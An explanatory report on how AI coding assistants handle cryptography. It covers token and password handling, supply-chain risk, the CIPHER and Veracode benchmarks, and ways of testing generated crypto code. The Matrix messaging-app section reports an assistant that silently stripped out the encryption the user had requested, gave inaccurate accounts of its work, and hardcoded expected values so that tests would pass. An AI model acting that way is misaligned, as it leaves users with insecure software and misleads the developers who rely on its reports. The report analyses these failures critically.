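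An expiry time in the token has no effect unless the checking function enforces it. In the sample above, a token without an expiry time causes an error, which is the safe outcome. Codex's Next.js token also contained the user's role. If the application trusts that role, a demoted administrator keeps administrator powers until the token expires.

Even a perfect function fails if the secret is weak. Anyone with one valid token can test guesses at the secret on their own computer, and HMAC-SHA256 is fast, so the secret has to be long and random. With PyJWT, one of the libraries that Claude Code chose, most of this work shrinks to one line:

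```python
claims = jwt.decode(token, secret, algorithms=["HS256"])
```

The programmer still has to supply a good secret and specify the permitted algorithm, but the library compares signatures safely and rejects expired tokens.

### The case for fewer packages

Codex's habit has an advantage, because an installed package runs with the application's own access to passwords, keys and files, and attackers target the people who publish packages. Ong and Vikati report that on March 31, 2026, an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package with about 83 million downloads a week, and published two versions that installed remote-control malware. Earlier that month, a group called TeamPCP had compromised three security and AI tools within five days, partly through Python's package registry.

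Coding agents add to this exposure. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* notes that agents install packages on their own and that many developers let them do so without approving each step. Neither agent in the test pinned the versions of its packages. If an attacker had just poisoned bcrypt or PyJWT, a fresh installation would have picked up the malware, a much worse problem than comparing signatures with `==`.

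For password storage, this argument supports Codex's choice. Python and Node.js already include slow password-hashing functions, so Codex avoided an extra package without inventing its own scheme. Its only error was the iteration count.

The argument is weaker for tokens. Python's standard library provides HMAC but no function that checks a JWT, so avoiding PyJWT means writing the checks by hand. A flaw in PyJWT affects many sites, but many people are looking for such flaws and one update fixes them all. A flaw in a token function that an agent wrote for one application stays there until somebody reads the function. The risk from packages is also easier to reduce. The security company Socket flagged the malicious axios versions within six minutes, so a project that pins its dependencies and waits a few days before accepting new versions would have avoided them.

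Codex could have avoided both risks if the prompt had not required JWT. A site can instead give each user a long random string at login and look it up in the database on every request. Python's standard library generates such strings securely, and the site doesn't need signing code that could contain mistakes.

### When new cryptographic code is reasonable

In *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography*, Valsorda describes writing cryptographic library code with an AI assistant's help. He maintains cryptographic code for the programming language Go and spent four days implementing ML-DSA, a signature algorithm designed to withstand quantum computers. His signatures matched the published known-answer test vectors, but his verification function rejected every valid signature.

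He gave the problem to Claude Code, running the older model Opus 4.1. Within minutes, it found that his code extracted the leading bits of a value that another function had already reduced to its leading bits. Valsorda then restored an earlier version of his work with two bugs he had already fixed. One was a pair of wrong constants that had cost him an hour or two. The other was a value 32 bits long that should have been 32 bytes. Claude Code found the constants and stopped, although the tests still failed, and it found the short value in a fresh session. (Valsorda discloses that Anthropic had given him a free subscription.)

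Valsorda wrote the algorithm himself and asked the assistant only where the errors were. He threw away its first fix and restructured the code instead. He argues that this kind of work doesn't require trusting the model, because an expert can quickly check a suggested location.

The test vectors mattered as much as his expertise. All three bugs produced a visible failure because NIST had specified exactly what ML-DSA should do. The letter-swapping ciphers from Perry and colleagues' study had no such reference because they were newly invented. Published JWT examples can confirm that a program computes the right signature, but a valid example doesn't show whether the program would accept an expired token or one marked "none".

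### A messaging app that lost its encryption

Home-made cryptography counts as a substitution when the user has asked for an established design. Privacy International's *Bad Vibes* documents one such case, in which an experienced developer working with the campaign group used AI coding tools to build software for Matrix, an open messaging system. Matrix's specification includes end-to-end encryption, which allows only the sender and the recipient to read a message.

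The first version of the messaging app sent everything unencrypted. When the developer pointed this out and asked for end-to-end encryption, the assistant invented its own scheme, although the app was supposed to follow the Matrix specification. As a result, people using other Matrix apps couldn't read the messages. The developer then asked for Matrix's encryption standard by name, and the assistant chose Olm, which Privacy International describes as a protocol deprecated in 2024. However, Matrix's developers had retired the old Olm software library, and its replacement, Vodozemac, implements the same protocol. The assistant had therefore chosen an outdated library, but arguably not a different scheme.

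As the developer reported further problems, the assistant began removing the encryption without saying so, until messages were again sent as plain text. The app continued to send and receive messages as before. Privacy International adds that the assistant gave inaccurate accounts of its work throughout.

The matching server had a different cryptographic fault. A Matrix server identifies itself to other servers with a key, which it should generate randomly once and then store. The assistant's code stored nothing and produced the same key at every start, so every copy of the server would have had the same identity, and anyone who installed the software would have held everyone else's private key. When the developer asked for tests, the assistant wrote the expected values into the program so that the tests would pass.

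This is one developer's experience, and Privacy International doesn't identify the assistant or model behind each project or publish the full exchanges. The case can't show how often assistants strip out encryption that a user has requested, but it does show that this has happened, and that an experienced developer who had caught two earlier mistakes could not get the requested design by asking again. The assistant eventually started on Vodozemac but never finished, and the only encrypted messages the app sent used the home-made scheme.

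## Asking for security: the CIPHER benchmark

The developer of the messaging app made each request more specific than the last. A benchmark called CIPHER tests on a larger scale how much the wording of a request matters. Its creators, who described it in February 2026, put together 150 Python tasks that involve cryptography and wrote three prompts for each one. The insecure prompt asks for a particular flaw, the neutral prompt describes only the task, and the secure prompt tells the model to avoid the flaw. A set of three on fixed initialization vectors might look like this (the wording here is only an illustration):

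| Wording | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Insecure | Write a Python function that encrypts a message with AES. Use a constant initialization vector to keep it simple. |
| Neutral | Write a Python function that encrypts a message with AES. |
| Secure | Write a Python function that encrypts a message with AES. Generate a new random initialization vector for every message. |

Seven models wrote five programs for each of the 450 prompts, or 2,250 programs per model and 15,750 in total. The researchers used GPT-4o and some rule-based checks to judge the programs. GPT-4o received the code with numbered lines and a list of 58 types of flaw, and had to cite the lines that showed each flaw it reported. It judged every program several times, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

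This table shows the share of programs with at least one flaw:

| Model | Insecure | Neutral | Secure | Flaws per program, all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 68.8% | 64.0% | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 65.3% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 90.2% | 88.2% | 1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.5% | 1.22 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 84.5% | 71.3% | 72.8% | 1.16 |
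| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 62.9% | 53.7% | 51.3% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 81.7% | 76.1% | 73.3% | 1.10 |
| All seven | 76.9% | 74.2% | 71.7% | |

Changing the wording from neutral to secure lowered the overall rate by only 2.5 percentage points. Gemini improved most, by 7.2 points, while GPT-5.1 Codex and CodeLlama did very slightly worse. The 5,250 programs for each wording come from only 150 tasks, so they are weaker evidence for even this small improvement than programs from 5,250 separate tasks would be.

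The CIPHER paper also reports that rates remain at 56–89% under secure prompting, but those are the models' overall rates across the three wordings. With the secure wording alone, the range is only slightly lower, at 51.3% to 88.2%.

The insecure wording had a less predictable effect. GPT-5.1 Codex, Gemini and Claude produced fewer flawed programs when the prompt asked for a flaw than when it didn't. They may sometimes have refused, or written something safer than the prompt requested, which would be a substitution in the user's favour, like using AES-GCM-SIV for AES-GCM. Asking for something simple may also have led to shorter programs with less to get wrong.

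### Target and collateral flaws

Each task has a *target flaw*, the one that the insecure prompt asks for and the secure prompt warns against. Any other flaw in the program is *collateral*. Here is a function that a model might write for the secure prompt above:

```python
import os
from cryptography.hazmat.primitives import padding
from cryptography.hazmat.primitives.ciphers import Cipher, algorithms, modes

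def encrypt(key, message):
    iv = os.urandom(16)
    padder = padding.PKCS7(128).padder()
    padded = padder.update(message) + padder.finalize()
    encryptor = Cipher(algorithms.AES(key), modes.CBC(iv)).encryptor()
    return iv + encryptor.update(padded) + encryptor.finalize()
```

This program generates a new random initialization vector for every message, so it avoids the target flaw. But CBC doesn't authenticate messages, so CIPHER counts the program as flawed, just as it would if the initialization vector were fixed.

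The overall rate therefore falls only when the targeted flaw was a program's only one. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a fixed initialization vector, and 17 of those also lack authentication. If the secure wording corrects all 20 vectors, only three programs become free of flaws, so the rate drops by three points even though every model followed the instruction.

The researchers separately charted how often the target flaws appeared under the secure and insecure wordings. They report that secure prompts "often succeed in discouraging the explicitly targeted vulnerability" while other weaknesses remain. This is the closest CIPHER comes to testing a specified design, because the prompt states a requirement and the researchers check whether the code meets it. "Often" is imprecise, but it implies that some programs had a flaw the prompt had ruled out. The benchmark also compares telling a model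 to avoid a flaw with telling it to include one. A programmer who adds a requirement to an ordinary prompt would probably see a smaller change, since some programs would have met the requirement anyway.

The published averages suggest that most of the flaws were collateral. GPT-5.1's programs averaged 0.96 flaws, and 70.0% had at least one, so the flawed programs averaged about 1.37. At least 63% of the flawed programs must therefore have had exactly one flaw. If that flaw had usually been the target, a wording that often removes the target would have made far more programs flaw-free than it did.

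Missing authentication accounts for about a quarter of the flaws GPT-4o reported. A prompt about initialization vectors, salts or key lengths gives a model no particular reason to add authentication. The researchers suggest that models meet the requirement stated in the prompt without securing the rest of the program.

### What counts as a flaw

The instructions given to GPT-4o may have inflated the figure for missing authentication. They included a warning not to assume that missing code is correct, and the line "if authentication is missing, flag it". This rule is sensible for a program that sends encrypted messages by itself, but too strict for a function whose output another part of the system will authenticate. GPT-4o had only the code, so it couldn't distinguish the two cases.

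For the same reason, CIPHER can't measure how faithfully a program follows a request. Suppose a user asks for AES in CBC mode because an older system has to read the messages. The function above follows that request, but GPT-4o would flag it, just as it would if the user had asked for AES-GCM and the function had substituted CBC.

One of CIPHER's flaw types could count against a program for doing what the user asked. CIPHER defines an "inflexible signature algorithm" as one fixed in the code in a way that prevents a safe switch to another. A user who asks for ECDSA signatures will normally get a program that always uses ECDSA. Accepting only one algorithm is also the safe way to check a JWT. This flaw type hardly affects the totals, since GPT-4o flagged it only 22 times in 15,750 programs.

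GPT-4o also had to ignore comments. This protects the results from misleading comments, such as ChatGPT's "a secure method" above a single SHA-256 hash. But a key marked "example only, replace before use" also counts the same as an unmarked one, so CIPHER doesn't separate disclosed weaknesses from undisclosed ones. Hardcoded keys were common, with 395 in Gemini's programs and 266 in Claude's, and some were presumably placeholders.

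The researchers checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand on 210 of the 15,750 programs, or 1.3%. They report the share as 9.33%, but that is 210 out of 2,250, the number of programs from a single model. A sample of that size can reveal a common mistake, but it can't establish GPT-4o's accuracy on each of 58 types of flaw.

The researchers describe only one recurring mistake by the judge, GPT-4o. It wrongly flagged simple hashing functions for departing from the prompt, which had asked only for SHA-256, because the code also allowed SHA-384 and SHA-512. It is hard to see how GPT-4o could have made this objection without the prompt. It may have been given more than its instructions suggest, or the explanation may be the researchers' rather than GPT-4o's.

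The CIPHER paper argues that the judge's errors mainly affect the absolute rates, not the comparisons, because the same judge assessed every program. This is convincing for comparisons between the three wordings, where the same models attempted the same tasks. It is less convincing for comparisons between models, because the judge, GPT-4o, may assess some styles of code better than others. The paper also warns that GPT-4o may share blind spots with the two other OpenAI models in the test.

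### Veracode's much lower failure rate

*Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026), from the code-scanning software company Veracode, reports a far lower failure rate for cryptography than CIPHER. Models passed 86.71% of Veracode's tests for weak cryptographic algorithms and failed about 13%. In CIPHER, 74.2% of programs had a flaw under the neutral wording. Neither Veracode's prompts nor CIPHER's neutral prompts asked for security.

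The age of the models doesn't explain the gap. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) covers GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5, the generation that CIPHER tested, and gives a pass rate of 86%. That figure must include older models, because the pass rates for the four types of flaw in the test average about 49%, while the 11 newest models averaged 56% across the same four types. Veracode found that the pass rate for cryptographic algorithms rose until about late 2024 and then levelled off, which suggests that current models do slightly better than 86.71%.

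The gap exists mainly because the two tests count different things. Veracode gives a model a function with part of its body removed and a comment describing what the missing code should do. Twenty of these tasks, five in each of four programming languages, involve a choice between a sound cryptographic algorithm and a broken or risky one. For these tasks, Veracode's static analyser checks only whether the code uses a broken or risky algorithm. A program that uses AES-GCM with a hardcoded key and a repeated nonce could pass this check because AES-GCM is a sound algorithm, whereas CIPHER would record two flaws.

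A closer comparison reverses the order. Of the flaws for which CIPHER publishes counts, the nearest to Veracode's is the use of MD5 or SHA-1 where security depends on the hash. GPT-4o flagged it 206 times, or in at most 1.3% of the programs. But this rate understates how often models choose a weak hash when a task needs one, because many CIPHER tasks don't call for a hash function, while all 20 of Veracode's tasks require a choice of algorithm.

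Veracode attributes the high pass rate to a model's ability to recognize the secure algorithm without knowing the rest of the program. A model does need that knowledge to check a nonce, which is safe only if no other call has used it with the same key. Veracode's figure is useful for judging whether assistants still choose outdated algorithms. It is weak evidence of whether the finished program is secure, and it doesn't measure whether a model would keep to an algorithm named in the prompt, because the tasks leave the choice of algorithm open.

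### Why a small model scored best

The best result in CIPHER belongs to Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, an open-weight model with only seven billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable programmer, had the worst. The number of times GPT-4o reported particular flaws gives a clue:

| Flaw | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 615 | 476 | 627 |
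| MD5 or SHA-1 | 45 | 4 | 20 |
| Weak key derivation | 37 | 76 | 229 |
| Predictable salt or nonce | 26 | 71 | 172 |
| Repeated nonce | 5 | 80 | 67 |
| Key stored without protection | 60 | 109 | 247 |

Qwen used outdated hashes more often than either of the larger models, and left out authentication more often than GPT-5.1. It did better on flaws that can occur only in a program that derives keys, handles nonces or saves keys to disk. This may be because Qwen wrote simpler programs that did fewer of these things. A function that takes a finished key as input can't derive it badly, and a program that encrypts one message can't repeat a nonce. Claude may have added key derivation, storage and a demonstration to the same task, giving GPT-4o more code in which to find flaws.

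CIPHER's scoring would allow this, because the researchers did not run the programs to see whether they worked. Veracode notes that a model can also pass its test by leaving out the risky operation, but found this extremely rare when it checked a small sample by hand. The risk seems greater in CIPHER, where the model writes the whole program and decides how much to include.

Model size alone can't be the explanation. CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder are about as small as Qwen, but roughly three-quarters of their programs had a flaw. CodeLlama used weak random-number generators 237 times, compared with 21 for Qwen. Veracode found almost no relation between model size and security across its four types of flaw, with average pass rates of 53% for large models and 51% for small ones. Comparing the lengths of the CIPHER programs and checking which ones worked would test the conjecture directly.

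### Other tests of security prompts

Like CIPHER, *Broken by Default* (2026) found that asking for security had a small effect. It tested five models on 50 programming prompts, with and without an instruction to follow security best practices. With the instruction, the average share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%. Cryptography and authentication improved modestly, while errors in memory allocation hardly changed. Llama 3.3 70B did two percentage points worse with the instruction, a difference of one program out of 50.

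Security prompts tend to have larger effects when they address the same issues that the test checks. In an experiment on 400 generated web applications, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reported about a third fewer findings per application when the prompt included a fixed paragraph of security requirements. Most of the reduction came from settings such as security headers and cookie options, which a developer can list one by one and a scanner can check from outside the application. We can't learn much about cryptography from this result, because such a scanner can't detect a bad salt or a fast hash. The paper also recommends naming the libraries to use, not only the capabilities, which is a step towards a specified design.

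Prompts that describe a particular weakness do better still. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one method that reduced vulnerabilities by 94.5% on LLMSecEval, the prompt set Morkonda and colleagues drew on. The method combines advice on the weakness relevant to each task with general rules and precautions for the programming language. This result is compatible with CIPHER's small overall change, because CIPHER's overall rate also counts weaknesses that the advice in its prompts did not cover. Each LLMSecEval prompt centres on a known weakness, so advice can address it directly, as the list of misuse patterns did for GPT-5.5 in the Java study.

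Stronger security prompts can also lead a model to write a program that doesn't do what the user asked for. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) tested GPT-4o and a Llama model on 424 Python tasks. Stronger prompts did not consistently reduce the share of programs with weaknesses. With GPT-4o, they mainly replaced severe weaknesses with milder ones. The stronger prompts also often caused what the researchers call *semantic drift*, where a rewrite made for security changes what the program does. The researchers propose running functional tests on the rewritten programs to measure how often they keep their original behaviour.

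## Why weaker code passes functional tests, and which checks catch it

Functional tests can show whether a program still does its job after a rewrite, but they are a poor guide to whether its cryptography is sound. The argument has four steps:

1. A functional test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones.
2. A claim that the code is secure covers everything a feasible attacker might do, including sending inputs that nobody thought to test and working on a stolen file without running the program at all.
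3. A weak design and a strong one can both give the expected output on every tested input.
4. Code can therefore pass all its functional tests and still be insecure.

Running more functional tests doesn't expose weaker cryptography. Encryption is usually tested with a *round trip*, which encrypts a message, decrypts the result and checks that the message comes back. Base64 would pass this test for every possible message, though it hides nothing. For passwords, SHA-256 and Argon2id differ in how much time and memory an attacker needs for each guess, but a login check gives the same yes or no with either.

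Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected 200 real cases of insecure code passing functional tests for a benchmark called SusVibes. They searched open-source Python projects for security fixes that came with new tests. For each fix, they took the code from just before it, deleted the flawed feature and wrote a request for a coding agent to rebuild it. They kept a task only if the original flawed code failed the security tests but passed the project's functional tests, which averaged about 69 per task.

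Many security properties have consequences that a test can check. If encryption conceals repeated messages, encrypting the same message twice must give different results, and if it detects tampering, an altered file must cause an error. The security tests in SusVibes rely on this to expose flaws. In one task, an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the function that checks passwords in Django, a Python web framework. Its version returned immediately if the password was missing or unusable. Django takes longer than that to respond when a username doesn't exist, so an attacker could use the response time to find out which accounts were real. A test of the function's answer would pass because the answer was correct, but a test that checked whether the slow hash function had run would fail.

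The objection correctly shows that tests can prove code insecure, but passing them doesn't prove it secure, because each test checks only one consequence and the flaw may lie in another.

### Five encryption schemes and five tests

Suppose a user asks for AES-256-GCM with a new random nonce for each message, stored in front of the ciphertext. This Python function runs five tests on whatever the assistant delivers:

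```python
from cryptography.hazmat.primitives.ciphers.aead import AESGCM

def attempt(function, *args):
    try:
        return function(*args)
    except Exception:
        return None

def check(encrypt, decrypt, key, wrong_key):
    message = b"PAY 100 TO ALICE"
    box = encrypt(key, message)
    altered = bytearray(box)
    altered[12] ^= 1                       # flip one bit after the nonce
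    return [
        attempt(decrypt, key, box) == message,            # round trip
        attempt(decrypt, wrong_key, box) != message,      # wrong key fails
        encrypt(key, message) != box,                     # encryptions differ
        attempt(decrypt, key, bytes(altered)) is None,    # alteration rejected
        attempt(AESGCM(key).decrypt, box[:12], box[12:], None) == message,
    ]
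```

The last test uses a vetted library to open what the program encrypted. Here is how five schemes do:

| | Round trip | Wrong key fails | Two encryptions differ | Altered ciphertext rejected | Independent AES-GCM can decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-GCM, random nonces | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AES-GCM, fixed nonce | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| AES-ECB | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Fail** |
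| Repeating-key XOR | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Fail** |
| Base64 | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Fail** |

AES-GCM with a fixed nonce fails only the test that encrypts the same message twice and checks that the outputs differ. They match because the same key, nonce and message always give the same output. An independent library can still decrypt the data because it reads the nonce from the start of the data and can't detect that the program has used it before.

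Decrypting ECB ciphertext with the wrong key usually produces invalid padding and raises an error. About one time in 256, the padding looks valid and the function returns garbage. Neither outcome recovers the message, so ECB passes the wrong-key test. The result for altered ciphertext depends on which byte changes. The message here fills exactly one block, so the program adds a second block that contains only padding. Altering the first block scrambles the message without causing an error. Altering the second would usually make the padding invalid and cause an error, so ECB would probably pass a test that changed the last byte.

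Repeating-key XOR combines the message with the key, repeating the key as needed. Decrypting with a wrong key gives garbage, which is enough to pass the functional tests. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, so the "PAY 900" attack on CBC works here too. Anyone who knows one message and its ciphertext can XOR them to recover as much of the key as the message covers.

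Base64 has no key, so a Base64 function that accepts one ignores it and returns the message whatever key the user supplies. A developer who wrote only the first two tests would reject Base64 and accept everything else in the table, including XOR.

Encrypting twice happens to separate the sound scheme from the other four, but it won't in general. AES in CBC mode with a random initialization vector would pass that test and fail the two after it. A program that uses a message counter starting from zero as its nonce passes all five tests, then repeats its nonces every time it restarts. If a program randomizes only two bytes of the nonce, encrypting twice has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing a repeat. After about 300 messages under the same key, the chance of a repeat is about 50%.

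### A weak key that passes every test

A harder case is a program that hashes a password once with SHA-256 and uses the result as the key for AES-GCM with random nonces. The encryption is sound, so the program passes all five tests. A wrong password gives a wrong key, so decryption fails, and an independent AES-GCM library opens the file if the tester supplies the program's key. The only weakness is how quickly a thief can guess the password, which no test in the table measures.

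The independent test can catch this if it starts from the password instead of the key. The tester reads the salt from the file, runs a vetted Argon2id library with the requested settings, and tries to decrypt the file with the resulting key. If the program used SHA-256, or Argon2id with less memory than requested, the tester gets a different key and the decryption fails.

Such a test is possible only if the request specified the scheme, its parameters and the file layout. If the user just asked for the file to be "encrypted securely", the tester can't compute an expected key, because Argon2id, scrypt and PBKDF2 would all be acceptable but give different keys. Naming the design would therefore make a substitution much easier to detect, even if it didn't improve the assistant's choice.

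### Testing password storage

For password storage, the equivalent of a round-trip test checks that the right password works and a wrong one does not, so a site that stores passwords in plain text passes it.

A better test looks at what the program stores. Argon2 libraries usually save a hash as one line of text that includes the name of the scheme and its settings:

```
$argon2id$v=19$m=65536,t=3,p=4$<salt>$<hash>
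```

Here `m=65536` means 64 MiB of memory and `t=3` means three passes. A tester can check this label against the request and then use a vetted library to verify the hash itself:

```python
import argon2

stored = register("sunshine7")              # the program under test
settings = argon2.extract_parameters(stored)
assert settings.type is argon2.Type.ID
assert (settings.memory_cost, settings.time_cost) == (65536, 3)
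argon2.PasswordHasher().verify(stored, "sunshine7")   # error on a mismatch
```

| What the program computes | Right password works, wrong one doesn't | Label matches the request | Independent Argon2id verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon2id, 64 MiB | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Argon2id, 32 KiB, labelled correctly | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| SHA-256, labelled correctly | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** |
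| SHA-256, labelled as Argon2id with 64 MiB | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |

The label check and the verifier catch different programs, so a tester needs both. The verifier accepts the 32 KiB hash because it reads the memory setting from the label, and the hash is correct for that setting. The false label in the last row passes the label check but fails the verifier. To pass it, the program would have to store the Argon2id output for that password, salt and memory setting, which it could feasibly get only by running Argon2id.

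A few flaws would still get through, though tests for some of them are easy to add. Registering the same password twice reveals a fixed salt, because the two stored lines match. Running the tests on the production server as well as the programmer's machine exposes a weak fallback branch. A second, faster hash stored somewhere else, as in Apple's iOS 10 backups, is much harder to notice. The slow hash in those backups was genuine and would have passed the tests.

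A timing test can't confirm that a program uses Argon2id. It would catch a single SHA-256 hash, which takes about a microsecond, because Argon2id with 64 MiB takes thousands of times longer. But a program could pass by computing SHA-256 and then pausing, and someone who stole the hashes could guess passwords without the pause. A long loop of SHA-256 would also pass, even though graphics cards run such loops efficiently.

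### Known-answer tests and Wycheproof

A known-answer test checks the code's output against published values, rather than against a second implementation as in the tests above. For AES-GCM, each set of values, called a *test vector*, contains a key, a nonce, a message, and the correct ciphertext and tag.

Code can handle every valid input correctly and still accept input it should reject. *CRYPTOSCOPE* (Li, Ji et al., 2025) mentions a 2022 flaw in Oracle's Java that let attackers forge ECDSA signatures. Tests that used only genuine signatures would not have revealed it.

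Wycheproof, a collection of test vectors, includes such cases. Google developed it and a community of contributors now manages it, according to Trail of Bits' *Wycheproof*. C2SP, which hosts the project, says library developers can use the vectors to test their code against known attacks and implementation bugs. The collection has 316 vectors for AES-GCM alone, and Li and colleagues credit the project with helping to uncover more than 40 bugs.

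Trail of Bits, a security company, recommends tools other than Wycheproof for finding timing leaks and unknown bugs. Wycheproof also covers only established algorithms, so it has no test vectors for a cipher an assistant made up. The tester can still run the vectors for the algorithm the user requested, and the made-up cipher will fail them.

The larger gap is in how a program uses a library. Go's AES-GCM test reads the key and nonce from each test vector because the expected ciphertext depends on both, so it can't check how an application chooses them. Gemini's Rust program called an established library but repeated the nonce, a flaw that would remain even if the library passed every vector.

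For most generated code, known-answer tests are useful mainly where the assistant wrote the algorithm itself or wrapped it in its own function. If the program just calls a vetted library, the tests repeat checks that the library's maintainers have probably already run.

### Rules and misuse detectors

A team can also check the source code, most simply by banning certain calls, such as MD5 or ECB, and requiring others, such as Argon2 in the login module. These rules take little effort to run on every change and would catch many of the substitutions described so far.

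A ban covers only the names on its list, however, so it misses the letter-swapping ciphers from Perry and colleagues' study, which call no cryptographic function. Small changes in spelling can also defeat a rule. CryptoGuard missed a program that wrote `"des"`, although Java accepts the lower-case name for the obsolete cipher DES (Masood and Vargas Martin, 2024, *Beyond Static Tools*). The paper also gives the example `"AES".replace("A", "D")`, which selects DES although "DES" never appears in the code. A rule that requires a call may pass code in which the call protects nothing. The fallback program near the start of this report, for example, contains a proper Argon2id call that its server never reaches.

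Rule-based scanners can miss many weaknesses that people find by reading the code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a test on code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while people reading the code found it in 73.84%. The test covered many kinds of weakness besides cryptography. Two other results are consistent with it, since CodeQL raised only false alerts on the Rust programs and four scanners found nothing in Codex's login code.

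Specialised detectors such as CryptoGuard go further, because they trace where a salt or key came from. Masood and Vargas Martin compared three of them with GPT-4o-mini on Java programs from two benchmarks, CryptoAPI and OWASP. Both benchmarks mix programs that misuse cryptography with safe ones. The last row of this table isn't a tool but shows what a reviewer would score by flagging every program:

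| | CryptoAPI: misuses found (of 144) | CryptoAPI: safe programs flagged (of 37) | OWASP: misuses found (of 477) | OWASP: safe programs flagged (of 498) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoGuard | 120 | 19 | 437 | 27 |
| CogniCrypt 4.0.1 | 113 | 28 | 259 | 200 |
| Snyk Code | 93 | 30 | 477 | 498 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 141 | 37 | 477 | 498 |
| Flagging everything | 144 | 37 | 477 | 498 |

CryptoGuard did best overall. It found 92% of the misuses in the OWASP programs and wrongly flagged 5% of the safe ones, but it wrongly flagged about half of the safe programs in CryptoAPI.

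Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss many substitutions, because it compares the code with a list of bad practices rather than with the user's request. If a user asks for Argon2id and gets PBKDF2 with a random salt and 10,000 rounds, CryptoGuard wouldn't flag it, because its minimum is 1,000 rounds. A rule against broken hash functions also wouldn't catch SHA-256 used to hash passwords, because SHA-256 is sound for other purposes.

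### Language models as reviewers

Masood and Vargas Martin conclude that GPT-4o-mini outperformed the static tools on CryptoAPI and on a third benchmark of deliberately disguised misuse. Their own counts give little support for this conclusion, because GPT-4o-mini flagged every safe program in all three benchmarks. They ranked the tools by F-score, which combines the share of misuses found with the share of alarms that were correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 87.6% on CryptoAPI, but flagging everything would have scored 88.6%. On the other two benchmarks, the model did flag everything.

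Masood and Vargas Martin argue that missing a real flaw is worse than raising a false alarm, so the share of misuses found should count for more. That is reasonable for choosing between tools that can tell safe code from unsafe code, but GPT-4o-mini's verdicts almost completely failed to distinguish the two. Masood and Vargas Martin attribute the false alarms to the model recommending best practices even where nothing was wrong. Its explanations may still have been useful, since it also had to give the line and the reason for each alarm. The model dates from July 2024 and is far behind current ones, which may well do better.

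Li and colleagues built CryptoScope to improve how models review cryptographic code. It has a model summarize the code, compare it with a reference description of the algorithm, and look up relevant entries in a collection of more than 12,000 pieces of cryptographic knowledge. The reference comparison covers 42 common algorithms and is the closest any of these studies comes to checking code against a specified design.

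CryptoScope's evaluation used six models and 92 flawed pieces of code, mostly from published vulnerabilities. CryptoScope raised the score for DeepSeek-V3's explanations from 80.7 to 90.1 and for GPT-4o-mini's from 65.7 to 79.1, as judged by another model. Every piece of code had a flaw, so the test couldn't measure false alarms, which made GPT-4o-mini's verdicts useless in the Java comparison.

CryptoScope also found nine flaws in 20 open-source projects, including ECB mode combined with weak key derivation in one project and a low iteration count in a PBKDF2 implementation. A functional test would be unlikely to catch either. Li and colleagues don't say how many other alarms they dismissed to find the nine.

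### When one agent writes the code and the tests

Coding agents often write tests for their own code, and an agent that misinterprets the design will probably repeat the error in its tests. Codex wrongly labelled 210,000 rounds of PBKDF2 with SHA-256 as OWASP's recommendation, and a test by the same agent might well have checked for 210,000.

A test can't show that code uses the right algorithm if the agent got the expected value by running that same code. Suppose the agent writes a function called `argon2id` that computes SHA-256, runs it once and copies the output into a test. This looks like a known-answer test, but it only checks that the function's output hasn't changed. If somebody later corrects the function to use Argon2id, the test will fail and make the correction look like a bug. The assistant in the Matrix project went further and wrote the expected values into the program itself.

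Weaker code can pass functional tests when the tests lack an independent source for the right answer. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (Kozyreva and Hoque, 2026) shows how much that source matters. In the experiment, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote 1,500 programs that generate test inputs for a widely used type of digital signature. Each prompt contained an altered version of the signature format's rules, so that the inputs would test how cryptographic libraries handle malformed signatures.

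Nearly all of the programs ran (99.8%), but only 17.5% faithfully followed the rules in the prompt. A developer who checked only whether the programs ran would have found almost nothing wrong. Some of the altered rules contradicted each other, so no program could have followed them completely.

The inputs still exposed 10 of 13 known kinds of flaw across 48 libraries, including all five that could let an attacker forge a signature. This worked because a formally verified checker, which the model hadn't written, determined the correct verdict for each input. An agent can therefore help write tests, even carelessly, as long as the expected results come from elsewhere, such as published vectors, a vetted library or a person who knows the design.

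### Working and secure code in 2026

*Capability Without Security*, published in July 2026 by the research organization The Weather Report, tested newer coding agents than Zhao and colleagues had. Ilya Kabanov, who runs the organization, gave the 200 SusVibes tasks to agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Depending on the model, 83–95% of the solutions worked, but only 24–36% both worked and were secure. Checkmarx, which sells software security testing, initiated and funded the study, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The Weather Report states that it kept full control of the design and conclusions.

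SusVibes and *Zombie CVEs*, Checkmarx's blog post about the study, count the 24–36% as a share of all tasks, but Checkmarx's download page describes it as a share of the working code. Of the solutions that worked, 65–75% still had the flaw that the original developers had fixed.

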